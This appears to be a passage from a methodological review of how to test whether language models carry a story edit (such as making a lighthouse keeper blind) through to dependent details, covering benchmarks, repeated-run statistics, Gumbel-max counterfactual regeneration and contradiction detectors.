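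These figures don't show how much Sonnet 4.6 favours Opus in EditPropBench. If Sonnet wrongly accepted one in ten of the 295 corrections it passed, the score would fall from 70.5 per cent to about 64. The comparison with the volunteer makes a much higher error rate unlikely, but it covered only 30 sentences, which is too few to rule out a rate of one in ten.

#### Synthetic papers

Because gpt-5-mini rephrased the papers, its high score on the mixed set may partly reflect an advantage in editing its own style of prose. Kikuta similarly warns that conversations written by GPT-5.5 may be easier for other GPT models.

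To see whether real papers contain the same kind of dependency, Kruthof had gpt-5-mini search 199 recent papers on language technology. It found descriptions that depended on a number, such as "large-scale", in 74 of them. The problem seems common, although this search relied on a model too. The search doesn't show how well models would edit those papers, for which nobody has a complete list of the sentences that need to change.

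### Finding a change and carrying it out

When a model leaves a green hull in a blind keeper's story, it may have failed to notice the problem or to think of a repair. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures for formatting in Microsoft Word. Its 280 tasks come from real documents. In each, one object, such as a table or picture, was reset to its default formatting, and an agent, meaning a model that can run programs, had to restore the original formatting. Another object of the same type always had the right formatting, so the agent could work out the answer from the document.

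Each task came with three versions of the instruction. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent or person got every property right.

| Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists every change | 62.9% | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| Says which object to match | 77.1% | 43.6% | 43.3% |
| Names only the object to fix | 40.7% | 25.7% | 34.0% |

Opus scored 22 percentage points lower when it had to infer the changes instead of reading them from a list. But even when it had the full list, it failed more than a third of the tasks. It did best when it could match a named object, perhaps because a program can copy formatting more easily than it can follow a long description.

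Ding and colleagues then tested the first step alone by asking GPT-5.5 to choose an object to match. It chose correctly in 81.2 per cent of the tasks, compared with the 25.7 per cent that it completed, so finding the right object was only part of its difficulty. Telling it both which object to match and which properties to change raised its success rate only from 43.6 to 45.4 per cent.

The agents sometimes damaged the rest of the document as well. With the least specific instruction, Opus left everything else intact in 89.6 per cent of its outputs.

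These percentages can't be applied to stories, because some of the failures were mistakes in using the software. For instance, agents corrupted files and chose the wrong codes for chart types. Replacing a green hull with the knock of an engine takes no technical skill, so in fiction, finding the required change is probably harder than making it.

The same design can be used here. An experimenter could ask for a blind Marta in every run and, in half of them, add the instruction "Change how she notices the trawler and how she recognises it." If the model removes the green hull only with this hint, it can make the repair but does not detect the need for it without help.

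### Edits that follow one another

Writers usually make more than one change, and each edit can create new dependencies. Suppose a model has made Marta blind and now has her recognise the trawler by the knock of its engine. If the next target edit turns the trawler into a rowing boat, the model also has to remove the engine. The same edit to the source text would not have affected the green hull. An experimenter who makes several edits therefore has to redraw the fact graph after each one.

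Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, built an editing system that automatically selects the passages connected to each edit, using a graph of the document drawn by a model. The system updates the graph before the next edit. Its consistency score was 86 per cent on 160 sequences of three to five dependent edits. One sequence adds a definition in one section, an example that uses it in another, and a reference to both in a third.

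Across all kinds of edit, the score averaged 76.5 per cent with the graph and 56.6 per cent when the models received the whole document instead. These averages don't isolate the benefit for repeated edits. The score comes from fixed rules that check things like cross-references, terms and section numbers, so it would miss a contradiction such as a blind keeper recognising a green hull. Wang and colleagues warn that the system may do worse on creative writing.

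### A fact graph for a change of hero

A graph for the lighthouse story shows which parts of this method suit fiction. Suppose the target edit replaces sharp-eyed Marta with Tomas, a man blind since birth.

| Detail | Depends on | Sentence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper's name is Marta | | 1 | Target edit |
| The keeper's eyesight is sharp | | 2 | Target edit |
| The keeper is "she" | The keeper's gender | 4, 6, 7 | Required change |
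| The keeper sees the trawler | Sight | 4 | Required change |
| The keeper knows the trawler by its green hull | Sight | 6 | Required change |
| The keeper takes a lantern | Sight, loosely | 7 | Optional change |

Sentences 3, 5 and 8, about the supply boat, the tide and the rescue, remain protected text.

For this edit, the experimenter should label each detail within a sentence, rather than labelling whole sentences as EditPropBench does. In sentence 7, for example, "she" must become "he", but the lantern can stay. Labelling details gives five required changes: three pronouns, the sighting and the hull.

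A program that replaced only names and pronouns would make three of the five changes and score 60 per cent, even though a blind Tomas still saw the trawler and its green hull. The experimenter should therefore give a separate score for the details that depend on sight, on which this program would get zero out of two.

Judging a correction is also harder in Tomas's case. When the dataset shrinks to 80 documents, the judge can check whether a sentence now describes it as small. But Tomas's blindness doesn't determine what should replace the green hull, so the judge has to decide whether a blind man could have known what Tomas knows in the rewrite.

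Kikuta provides a useful rule for optional changes. The annotator can mark a detail as optional, and the scorer then counts an error only if the model changes that detail to something wrong. For example, the model may have Tomas take the lantern or leave it behind, but it may not have him read the trawler's name by lantern light.

This rule works only if people agree on which changes are optional. Kikuta left out cases where people might disagree, but a story can contain many of them, such as the blind keeper's nineteen years in the post. Two people could label the story independently and score only the changes they both marked as required. The score would then be easier to defend, but the test would lose some of the subtle dependencies that make it difficult.

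An edit that only makes Marta timid requires no further changes, so ERA's denominator would be zero. An experimenter can still count contradictions and damage to protected text, but cannot use a fraction to measure whether the model reflected her timidity enough.

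## Separating the effect of the edit from chance

When Benzon repeated a prompt, his milkshake heroine faced a different threat. A difference between a source text and a single rewrite may therefore come from chance rather than the target edit.

Suppose an experimenter asks for one rewrite about a lazy prince and one about a prince with no adjective. The lazy prince sends his knights to fight the dragon, while the other prince fights it himself. This difference could be due to chance, even though it looks like an effect of laziness. If princes delegate the fight in half of all rewrites, whether or not they are described as lazy, a single pair will show this pattern one time in four.

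### Running both requests many times

Suppose the experimenter runs each request 20 times and gets these invented results:

| Request | Prince delegates | Prince fights |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy prince | 16 | 4 |
| Prince with no epithet | 3 | 17 |

The four lazy princes who fight and the three plain princes who delegate show how much the model varies when the request stays the same. She can measure this variation by comparing every pair of rewrites. The two rewrites differ in who fights in 115 of the 380 pairs from the same request (30 per cent) and in 284 of the 400 pairs from different requests (71 per cent). She can make the same comparison with a graded measure, such as the share of words that two rewrites have in common.

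Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the 40 rewrites, 19 of which have a delegated fight, were divided at random into two groups of 20, the delegated fights would split 16 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, about once in 11,000 tries (p = 0.00009).

An estimate can be imprecise even when p is small. The two rates differ by 65 percentage points, but with only 20 runs per request, the 95 per cent confidence interval (by Newcombe's method) is about 35 to 80 points. Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. If blindness raised the share of rewrites that lose the tide from 5 to 15 per cent, the experimenter would need about 140 runs per request to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

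The unit of analysis is the whole rewrite, because each run is a separate draw. Sentences within a rewrite depend on each other. Once the prince has sent his knights, the next sentences will probably show them riding out and fighting. Suppose the counts had been 12 and 7 out of 20, which gives an unconvincing p of 0.20. An experimenter who counted four sentences per rewrite as separate results could turn these into 48 and 28 out of 80, and the same test would then give a p below 0.01 without any new evidence.

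All 40 rewrites also come from one source text, so a claim about stories in general requires a comparison across stories. She could run both requests several times on each of ten stories and calculate one difference per story. If the lazy hero delegates more often in all ten, a sign test, which treats each story as a coin toss, gives a p-value of 0.002. Eight out of ten gives 0.11, which is weaker evidence.

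The experimenter should also choose which detail to compare before reading the rewrites. If she compares twenty unrelated details and treats any p-value below 0.05 as an effect, she should expect about one false alarm even if the edit has no effect on any of them.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't replace repeated runs. The program then picks the most probable token at each step, so repeats mostly agree, but the experimenter sees only one of the model's possible responses to each request. A trivial change in the wording can lead to a different response.

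### How often current models get everything right

Repeats are still necessary with the strongest models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent (range 80.5 to 92.4) when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the highest scorer.

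Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each of four independent tries gets all four right 89 per cent of the time. Probabilities multiply in a similar way within a single story edit. If a model makes each of five required changes 97 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, only 86 per cent of its rewrites will contain all five.

The exam's percentages don't apply directly to stories. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in testing, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Only two of the 136 families test causal and counterfactual reasoning. Still, the exam shows that one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, even on an easy task.

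### Reusing the random numbers

Repeated runs show how often an edit changes a detail, but not how one particular story would have gone with a different hero, because every new run also involves new random choices. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues try to answer that question in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) by reusing a story's original random numbers after an edit.

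Their method relies on a particular way of sampling, known as Gumbel-max. At each step, the network gives every token t a probability p(t). The program draws a random number u(t) for each token, called noise, and picks the token with the highest total:

ln p(t) + u(t)

The program can draw u(t) by picking a number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and calculating −ln(−ln r). With this noise, called Gumbel noise, the program picks each token with exactly the probability the network gives it. Gumbel-max therefore produces the same distribution of stories as ordinary sampling, but it separates the network's contribution from chance.

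Suppose the next word in a story about a prince can only be "fought" or "sent". The stored noise is 0.20 for "fought" and 0.30 for "sent". The table shows what happens if the experimenter changes the prince's epithet but keeps the same noise.

| Prince | Word | Probability | ln p | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No epithet | **fought** | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.20 | **−0.31** |
| | sent | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.30 | −0.62 |
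| Brave | **fought** | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.20 | **−0.16** |
| | sent | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Lazy | fought | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| | **sent** | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.30 | **−0.06** |

The plain prince and the brave prince both fight, but the lazy prince sends his knights. With this noise, "fought" wins if its probability stays above about 0.525.

The change from 0.60 to 0.70, an example from Chatzi and colleagues, illustrates counterfactual stability. The program picked "fought" when its probability was 0.60. Raising that probability and lowering the probability of "sent" can only widen the lead of "fought", so with the same noise the program must pick it again. With fresh noise, the program would pick "sent" for the brave prince in 30 per cent of runs. In general, another token can replace the original one only if the edit multiplies the new token's probability by a larger factor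 than the original's.

Reusing noise doesn't change the overall rates. In 100 runs, a plain prince fights in about 60 and sends his knights in the other 40. If the experimenter makes him lazy and keeps each run's noise, he switches to sending his knights in about 30 of the 60 and still sends them in the other 40. The total is about 70 runs, the same as fresh noise would give on average.

The method requires control over the sampler, which outsiders don't have with the leading commercial models. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every step. Starting the generator from the same seed isn't enough, because the edited run begins partway through the story and the program would use the numbers at the wrong places.

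### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B, an open model, for a short fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. In the story, Captain Lyra seeks the Golden Isle, which grants a single wish. She finds a chest of gold there, but the isle fades when she touches it, and she realises she has lost her crew and her family.

The researchers changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the opening sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged within a few words. Maeve seeks a sea goddess who grants eternal youth, and finds a box containing the secret that "the price of eternal youth was to never find it."

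With the original noise, the next sentence is identical. The one after it still begins "After a lifetime of searching", but "Lyra finally spotted the island" becomes "she finally spotted its shimmering shores". In this version, Maeve wishes for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, and he returns to her, which turns a sad story into a happy one.

It is tempting to say that the name Maeve caused the happy ending. The other edits that Chatzi and colleagues made to the same opening, again with the original noise, suggest otherwise:

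| Edit to the opening sentence | Ending |
|---|---|
| None | The gold vanishes, and Lyra is left alone |
| The ship gets a new name | A rival captain defeats Lyra and she loses her ship |
| "Endless sea" becomes "endless blue" | Lyra's lost love returns from the dead |
| "Trusty" disappears from "trusty ship" | The same as the original, except for the last few words |

The captain also gets her lost love back in the "blue" version, where her name is still Lyra, so a reunion doesn't depend on the name Maeve. Even a nearly meaningless edit can produce one.

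#### Why later differences have no single cause

Once one word differs, the model writes every later word in a new context. The switch from "Lyra" to "she" changed the context for the next word, and the phrase "its shimmering shores" changed it again. By the time Eamon appears, the model's output depends on both the new name and everything it has written since.

The first difference may be a side effect of the method. At that point in the original story, the stored noise favoured the token "Lyra". Because the noise is tied to specific tokens rather than to the captain's name in general, it gave "Maeve" no special advantage. The noise is also tied to numbered positions. If the new version has one token fewer, noise that favoured a noun in the original may now apply where a verb belongs.

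The experimenter can attribute the new story as a whole to the edit together with this noise, but she can't attribute each later difference to the edit separately. If a lazy prince delegates the fight and the king then holds a feast for the knights, the feast may follow from the delegation rather than from the prince's laziness. To check, she could write the delegation into a story about a prince with no epithet and see how often the feast appears.

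#### The edit-distance experiment

Chatzi and colleagues also tested whether reused noise keeps texts similar in general. They had Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B answer 2,000 questions. In each answer, they changed one token in the first half and, separately, one in the second half. After each change, they regenerated the rest of the answer both with fresh noise and with the original noise. They measured length-adjusted edit distance, which is based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another.

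Reusing the noise kept the new text closer to the original for both models at every setting tried. This confirms that the method works as designed, although stability makes some extra similarity almost certain. The answers were short replies to users' questions, so the experiment doesn't show how long a story would stay close to the original.

### Direct and total effects

An edit can affect a later detail directly or by changing another detail in between. For example, if the edit makes a prince lazy, the model might have him delegate the fight whatever his skills are. It might also give him a talent for jokes instead of swordsmanship, which makes a fight less likely. The total effect includes both routes. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter keeps the sentence about his talent fixed and has the model rewrite only the text after it.

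Chatzi and colleagues separated the effect of the edit from chance in a study of bias. They asked each model three times for census records of 50 fictional people. After they discarded people with no income, Llama's lists contained 114 people and Ministral's contained 158. Every record had the same fields in the same order, including sex, race, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education.

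To measure the direct effect of sex on income, the researchers changed the person's sex, kept every other detail that came before the income, and regenerated the income with the original noise. To measure the total effect, they regenerated everything after sex, so a man's occupation could also change when he became a woman. In Llama's records, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was changed, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The changes in income varied more when the details between sex and income could also change.

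The median incomes of men and women in Llama's original lists were equal, so comparing medians would have missed this pattern. This is a good reason to compare each person with an edited version of the same person.

However, the evidence is weaker than 114 people would suggest, because they came from only three lists and the model wrote each record with the earlier ones in its context. Education also comes after income in each record, so sex could not affect income through education. Similarly, regenerating a story from the fourth sentence can't change the first three.

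### Finding the noise behind an existing text

If nobody stored the noise used to generate a text, a researcher can sample noise that would have produced the same text. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) does this one token at a time, drawing noise that would have made the model choose each token in the text. Many sets of noise fit the same text and the method samples only one, so different runs can give different answers to the same question.

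Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study changes to the network instead of changes to a story. In one test, they altered the weights of GPT2-XL, an older model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, then regenerated 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 per cent of the new sentences put the museum in Rome. Other details also changed. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308, but in the new version Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. A pope fits the move to Rome, but the move doesn't require an earlier date.

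The researchers suggest that such changes come from side effects of the edit or from the model's associations with each city. They also note that small differences in wording "accumulate rapidly", so the new date may follow from the pope.

Later work uses the same sampler for other purposes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares two models by giving them the same noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) regenerates an AI agent's actions as if the user had asked for something else.

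### Objections to counterfactual stability

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that these methods are unnecessary for finding out what a model might have written after a different prompt, because one can run the model on that prompt. On his account, the original output provides no further information about the alternative.

His main argument is that the answer to "what would this story have been?" depends on the sampler. Suppose a prince is equally likely to fight or delegate, whether or not he is lazy, and a program decides by tossing a coin. Program A makes every prince fight on heads. Program B makes a lazy prince fight on tails and any other prince fight on heads. Both programs make each kind of prince fight half the time, so no amount of ordinary output can show which program is right. But if a prince who isn't lazy fought, program A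 implies that he would also have fought if he had been lazy, and program B implies that he would have delegated.

Stability favours the original outcome. Beckers gives an example with 1,000 equally likely values. If the edit leaves them all equally likely, stability keeps the original value every time, while a new run would repeat it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Gumbel-max also makes adjustments that stability doesn't require. In another of Beckers's examples, a new run would give two possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, but Gumbel-max changes these to 0.35 and 0.65.

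In proposing the method, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices of noise are possible, and defend theirs as simple and long used in models of human choice. Chatzi and colleagues tried a common sampler that lacks stability. Reusing its random numbers kept texts closer to each other than drawing new ones did, but not as close as Gumbel-max did. The resulting story therefore depends on the sampler in practice as well as in theory.

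Stability also applies to words, not their meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text adventure where a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In another scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise makes option 2 more likely again, so a cautious player can become a reckless one. Pona and colleagues classify the action, here as cautious or courageous, and carry over that classification instead of the token. In their tests, the resulting actions and texts were closer in meaning to the originals.

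These objections weaken claims about a single story, such as "this prince would have fought if he had not been lazy", but not the comparison of 16 in 20 with 3 in 20, because every correct sampler produces the same rates in the long run. Repeated runs are therefore the better basis for most claims about an edit, and they also work with commercial models.

### Writing another story or revising this one

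Regeneration, with either kind of noise, shows what the model would have written about another hero, not how it revises a story it can read. Eamon's return is not a mistake in regeneration, because the model could not see the old ending. If someone had given the model the whole story about Lyra and asked it only to rename her, the same ending would have been a mistake, because it would have replaced most of the protected text.

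McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) combine the two tasks in *Gumbel Machine*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a student's writing and asked for a similar version that would earn a different score. They also calculated noise that could have produced the student's text, then scaled it down and used it to make the new version's wording closer to the original. The table compares their trained model with and without this noise. Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and agreement with the requested score has a maximum of 1.

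| Writing | Noise | Similarity to the student's text | Agreement with the requested score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Fresh | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | Recovered | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Essays | Fresh | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Essays | Recovered | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For the summaries, using the recovered noise preserved more of the text with little downside. For the essays, it made the new versions more than twice as similar to the originals, but they matched the requested score much less well. McNichols and colleagues point out that students plan and revise, so noise recovered by treating them as language models only roughly approximates how they write.

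To test consistency, an experimenter could store the noise from a null edit, in which Marta keeps her sharp eyesight, and reuse it when asking for a blind Marta. The model would read the same source text both times, and only the requested keeper would differ. Noise recovered from the source text would be a poor choice because it would favour the green hull along with the bread and the tide. The experimenter would still need many pairs of edits, each pair with its own noise, to find out how often making Marta blind removes the hull.

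## Contradictions in rewritten stories, and whether models notice them

An experimenter who repeats an edit across many stories has hundreds of rewrites, all of which need checking for contradictions, and may want a language model to check them. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested how well models find contradictions, then used their best detector to check stories that other models had retold.

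### Planting a contradiction

Ahuja and colleagues started from human-written stories, including fairy tales, myths and legends, and planted contradictions in them in five steps:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes, such as a knight's courtesy.
2. GPT-4o rates how much the later acts depend on each fact. The researchers keep facts of middling importance, because reversing the others would change either nothing or the whole story.
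3. GPT-4-turbo rewrites the story with one fact reversed, making the changes that follow from it and as few others as possible.
4. The researchers join the original first act to the second and third acts of the rewrite.
5. GPT-4o examines the changed lines in the joined story five times. The story survives only if GPT-4o finds a contradiction at least four times.

The third step is a before-and-after edit, similar to Qin and colleagues' task. The fourth step turns a good rewrite into a flawed story. In one story, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he "did not see them again". The joined version keeps that line, but the girls are still there when two men carry in a corpse.

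Joining two versions doesn't always create a contradiction. If the rewrite makes Marta blind, the joined story has a sharp-eyed keeper who knows a trawler by the knock of its engine, which is possible. But if she starts out blind and the rewrite gives her sight, the joined story has a blind keeper who recognises a green hull, which is a contradiction.

At least three paid readers therefore judged each proposed contradiction, and a majority had to accept it. About 70 per cent passed, which left 207 flawed stories. The researchers added 207 unaltered stories to make a benchmark called FlawedFictions. Its 414 stories average 731 words. The fifth step may have made the test easier, because it removed any contradiction that GPT-4o could not recognise even with the lines marked.

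### What models and people caught

Nine undergraduates studying English took the same test on 50 of the stories, with three answers per story. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The last column below is calculated from the published scores.

| Reader | Accuracy | Flawed stories caught | Sound stories wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 64% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% |
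| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check of each error | 74% | 63% | 15% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 73% | 87% | 41% |
| o1, low effort | 71% | 44% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 64% | 45% | 17% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the students had the same accuracy but made different mistakes. The students mostly overlooked details. Claude caught more of the planted contradictions but also reported many that weren't there. For example, it flagged a contradiction when a character who had vowed not to try any suit more than once tried on several suits.

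Longer stories were much harder. On 200 fairy tales with an average of 2,703 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 56 per cent and the best model, o1, reached 61 per cent. More reasoning did not reliably help. On the shorter stories, o1 scored 71 per cent at low reasoning effort and 69 per cent at high.

### Retelling old tales in modern times

For the retelling experiment, Ahuja and colleagues asked several models to move the original short stories to the present day while keeping similar themes, characters and central conflict. Their detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the second check, flagged a contradiction in 14 per cent of the originals, 27 per cent of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53 per cent of those by GPT-4o-mini. The rates for the other models fell between those two.

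Some of the retellings had real gaps. In a Japanese legend, a sword rests in a shrine until an emperor's son wields it. In the modern version, a technology company locks the sword in a vault, and the founder of a start-up later has it. The model had updated the hiding place and the hero but had not explained how the founder got the sword out of the vault.

The talking horse is a more doubtful case. A farmer named Tom turns out his old horse, Charlie, who complains to a fox and later tells Tom that he deserves better. Tom apologises and shows no surprise at hearing a horse speak. Ahuja and colleagues count this as a plot hole because people in a modern setting would be astonished. But the retelling never establishes that animals can't talk. The fox has already knocked on Tom's door and spoken to him, so a reader could take the story as a fable set in modern times. Charlie's speech is a leftover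 only if the new setting also changed the rules of the story's world.

#### How many of the reports were false alarms

The detector flagged 14 per cent of the originals, but most of these may be false alarms. In the main test, the same detector wrongly flagged 15 per cent of sound stories. Human readers also reviewed 37 contradictions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without the second check, had reported in unaltered stories, and agreed with only eight. If the same share of the flagged originals had a real contradiction, that would be about 3 per cent of all the originals.

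False alarms alone can't explain the rise to 27 or 53 per cent unless they are more common in retellings. Suppose the detector catches 63 per cent of flawed retellings, as it did with flawed stories in the main test, and wrongly flags 14 per cent of sound ones. Then about 27 per cent of Haiku's retellings and 80 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's contained a real contradiction. These estimates are probably too high, since a mixture of magic and modern life gives the detector more to flag by mistake.

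The experiment also had no null edit. The researchers' test of summaries suggests that a model would have introduced many of the same contradictions if it had retold the tales in their original period. Models shortened 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each without changing the setting, and the detector flagged 31 per cent of the originals and at least 45 per cent of each model's summaries. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that a dragon was asleep for a year, left out the scene where his brothers wake him, and then had him chase a prince. Deleting protected text can therefore create a contradiction between sentences that the model copied correctly.

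A smaller test was more like the lighthouse edit. Ahuja and colleagues replaced the sound stories in FlawedFictions with GPT-4-turbo's complete rewrites from the third step, each with one fact reversed. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as before, so they apparently flagged these rewrites no more often than the human-written originals. Reversing one fact may introduce far fewer contradictions than moving a story to another century. But nobody checked these rewrites by hand, and both models miss many contradictions.

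### Contradictions in long stories that nobody edited

Models also contradict themselves when they write a story from scratch, so an experimenter should attribute to an edit only the contradictions beyond this background rate. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that rate in *Lost in Stories* with a benchmark, ConStory-Bench. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts supplied only a minimal plot, while others supplied an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an end.

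Another model, o4-mini, searched each story for 19 types of error in five categories:

| Category | Example of an error type |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot logic | A journey has two different durations |
| Characterisation | A character forgets someone they know |
| World-building and setting | A spell breaks the story's own rules of magic |
| Factual detail | A character's eyes change colour |
| Narrative and style | The point of view shifts without reason |

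GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest rate, 0.11 errors per 10,000 words. The rate was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.71 for GPT-4o and 3.66 for LongAlign-13B, a small open model. Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common. Stories written from a minimal plot usually had a higher rate than the other stories.

For six common types of contradiction, the original fact appeared on average 20 to 24 per cent of the way through the story and the contradiction 34 to 49 per cent of the way through. The average distance between them was 23 to 31 per cent of the story's length, or more than 2,000 words in a 9,000-word story. In the lighthouse story, Marta's eyesight and the trawler's green hull are mentioned only four sentences apart, so distance is unlikely to explain why a model leaves the hull in.

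#### How reliable the rates are

Li and colleagues tested the detector on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. It found 550 of them, so it probably misses many errors in ordinary stories too. Of its 622 reports, 72 matched no planted error. Two professional novelists found far fewer of the planted errors, about 14 or 17 per cent (Li and colleagues give both figures).

The detector's false alarms matter more when real errors are rare. Its 72 unmatched reports amount to 0.36 per story, about the same as the 0.37 errors per story that it reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 72 may have been real errors that nobody planted, but two of the five detections that Li and colleagues present as representative look like mistakes. In one, a narrator began hitchhiking "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says he has done it for about six years. The detector flagged a contradiction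 between ten years and six, but he could be speaking in 1996. In the other, the detector mistook a first-person narrator's description of a cabin for a switch to the third person.

The rates also depend heavily on who measures them. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, Wan and Chen (2026) applied a version of the benchmark to newer models that wrote stories of about 10,000 words in one go. They found 5.4 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both rates are higher than any that Li and colleagues reported, and more than ten times their rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count each type of error at most once per story. When Wan and Chen counted every contradiction, the rates were 8.0 and 9.3.

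Both teams also tested DOME, a program that writes from an outline and a record of earlier events. Li and colleagues found 1.0 errors per 10,000 words in its output, while Wan and Chen found 6.9 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newer models are unlikely to write so much worse, so a stricter detector would better explain the gap.

Wan and Chen found that a detector undercounts the contradictions in a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, so the measured rate of contradictions falls even when the writing is no better. *ConWriter* (2026) notes that some models had lower rates at 12,000 words than at 3,000. *MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates in the "low single digits" for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but those models worked within a system that plans, reviews and revises each story.

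At the rate Li and colleagues found for GPT-5, about one in 1,000 stories as long as the lighthouse story (85 words) would contain a contradiction. At the rate Wan and Chen found for GPT-5.6 Luna, counting every contradiction, one in 15 would. Both estimates may be too high, because a short story has fewer facts to contradict. An experimenter has to measure the background rate with her own null edits and the same scorer, rather than take it from either paper.

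### Surprise, ratings and two kinds of breach

A detector's report is only one sign that a model has registered a contradiction. De Langis and colleagues used 25 story pairs, including the one about the vegetarian who orders a cheeseburger, to compare six models' answers about a story with two measurements taken while the models processed it. The first was how low a probability the model assigned to the critical sentence. The second came from a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell the two versions of a story apart. The table shows how often each method separated consistent from inconsistent stories in four of the models.

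| Model | Classifier, at the critical sentence | Classifier, at the end of the story | Surprise | Model's own answers about coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 83% | 71% |

The models' own answers were usually the least reliable sign of a contradiction. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers applied the classifier and the surprise measure to the relevant part of the story, while the model had to find the contradiction among all the other sentences and then judge how much it mattered. The classifier may also have detected unexpectedness rather than inconsistency, as de Langis and colleagues acknowledge.

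Thinking text did not solve the problem. For example, Qwen3 8B's thinking text described a character's extra workouts before and after his walks as "a bit odd", although nothing in the story ruled them out.

#### Breaches of character and breaches of setting

In 15 of the pairs, the inconsistent version contradicts a character's established trait, as when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. In the other ten, it contradicts the setting, as when Tim puts on old faded jeans to go to a formal restaurant. de Langis and colleagues found that the models responded more strongly to contradictions of setting. They suggest that a model can recognise these from general knowledge, since many texts describe how people dress for formal restaurants. The model can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

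If so, a model should detect a leftover more easily after a change of setting than after a change of hero, but the evidence for this is thin. Perplexity increased more for settings, but those sentences were less predictable even in the consistent versions. With Llama 3.1 70B on the original stories, perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings and from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits. Across the six models, it rose on average about 1.9-fold for settings and 1.8-fold for traits. The classifier also did better on settings, but that result comes from only ten pairs.

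The comparison with people is even weaker. Readers spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the critical sentences in the setting stories and 1,914 on those in the trait stories, which is not a reliable difference. But these averages combine consistent and inconsistent versions, so they can't show whether contradicting the setting slows people down more than contradicting a character trait.

### Characters who know too much

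A blind keeper who recognises a green hull is using knowledge she couldn't have. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in two ways in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* In the first test, a model reads a short passage and chooses what a character will do next. In one passage, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who stops out of sight beside a bleeding man. Mark calls the dog and gets no response. The model should answer that he will look for Rufus, not that he will call an ambulance for a man he hasn't seen.

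In the second test, the model reads a whole story and decides whether a character acts on knowledge they could not have. GPT-5 rewrote one event in each of 500 stories to create such an error, and people checked the results. The other 500 stories had no such error. Guessing would score 50 per cent in every column below.

| Reader | Right next action | Sound stories accepted | Flawed stories caught |
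|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 93% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 28% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69% | 88% | 48% |
| People | 92% | 82% | 70% |

The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions in each test. The gap in the first test is still large, and the passages average only 93 words, so their length can't explain it. In the second test, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 had similar overall accuracy, 57 and 60 per cent, but Gemini called most stories flawed and GPT-5.4 called most of them sound.

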